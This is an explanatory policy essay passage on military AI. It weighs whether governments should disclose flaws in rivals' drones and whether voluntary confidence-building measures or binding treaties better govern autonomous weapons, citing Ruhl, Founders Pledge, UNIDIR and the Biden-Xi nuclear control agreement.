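The norm on reporting vulnerabilities is hardest to follow when the flaw is in an enemy's weapon. Suppose a government discovers a way to take over its rival's drones. It thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a third party will find the same flaw and use it in an attack that costs the government $5 billion, perhaps by starting a war by mistake. Leaving the flaw in place therefore has an expected cost of $100 million. But the government could also use the flaw itself if war broke out, which would be worth $1 billion. If it puts the chance of war at 5 percent, it should tell the rival, because keeping the flaw secret is worth only $50 million, but at 20 percent secrecy is worth $200 million and it should keep quiet.

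In this example, the government should warn its rival about the flaw only while the chance of war is below 10 percent, so warnings are least likely in a crisis, when a hijacked drone would be most dangerous. AI tools that find flaws quickly strengthen the case for warning because they make a criminal group more likely to find the same flaw. They also make the rival more likely to find and repair it without help.

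The calculation leaves out other drawbacks. A warning may reveal that the government has a spy in the rival's factory or has captured one of its drones. The rival may suspect that the suggested repair contains a trap, as Pakistan suspected of American nuclear locks. The rival will also have better weapons, and Horowitz and Scharre see the same problem in anything that improves an adversary's testing. Horowitz thinks the easiest methods to share are those that improve safety without improving capability, as the locks do, but he says it isn't clear how this would work for AI.

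A government that finds a flaw in a commercial part that both sides use can tell the manufacturer without contacting its rival. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws that its agencies discover, and it published the rules in 2017. Under those rules, officials weigh the benefit to defenders against the flaw's value for intelligence and military operations. The government generally doesn't reveal how many flaws it keeps secret.

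### Do voluntary promises hold?

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, thinks confidence-building measures deserve more support than a treaty does. Ruhl (2022) argues in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* that the greatest dangers are wars between major powers, including nuclear war. The summary in Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* recommends working with the few states most likely to build and use these weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two of them, instead of trying to include every state. According to the summary, a treaty-based ban is "not the most tractable solution", while confidence-building measures have a track record with militarily useful technologies.

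CCW members failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in November 2026, which supports Ruhl's view of what is achievable. UNIDIR (2023), the disarmament research institute, also turned to confidence-building measures, because it considered a blanket ban on AI technologies unrealistic. That argument is weaker, since hardly anyone in Geneva is asking for such a ban. States can also pursue both confidence-building measures and a treaty. Bruun and colleagues report that the UN Secretary-General, who wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, also encouraged states to consider regional confidence-building measures for military AI.

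Ruhl's approach has had one apparent success. Founders Pledge funded talks between American and Chinese experts, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* credits the agreement to years of patient work. But a funder isn't a neutral judge of its own grants, and the two countries probably gave up little by agreeing. Horowitz and Scharre predicted in 2021 that most states would sign such a pledge only if it matched what they already did.

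Critics reply that states break voluntary promises under pressure. Unsafe encounters between American and Chinese forces continued after the 2014 memorandum, which isn't a treaty. India and China had several agreements to keep their border calm, but their troops fought there in 2020 and at least 24 soldiers died. The 2024 CNAS report says both sides now regularly violate the agreements. It adds that the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, so the rules may have saved lives.

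This evidence doesn't clearly favour voluntary promises over binding ones. The 1972 agreement, the best of the examples Ruhl relies on, was legally binding, and the Soviets still broke it. Its success may have come more from its narrow subject and annual meetings than from its legal status. The comparison with the 2014 memorandum is also unfair, because China claims much of the sea where its forces meet American ones, whereas the Soviet and American navies mostly met in waters that neither claimed.

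How hard a promise is to keep probably matters more than whether it is called a treaty. An army whose drone has been hijacked wants its neighbour to know, so it has its own reason to keep a promise to report the hijacking. A promise to spend another year testing is much harder to keep when the army expects a war in six months.
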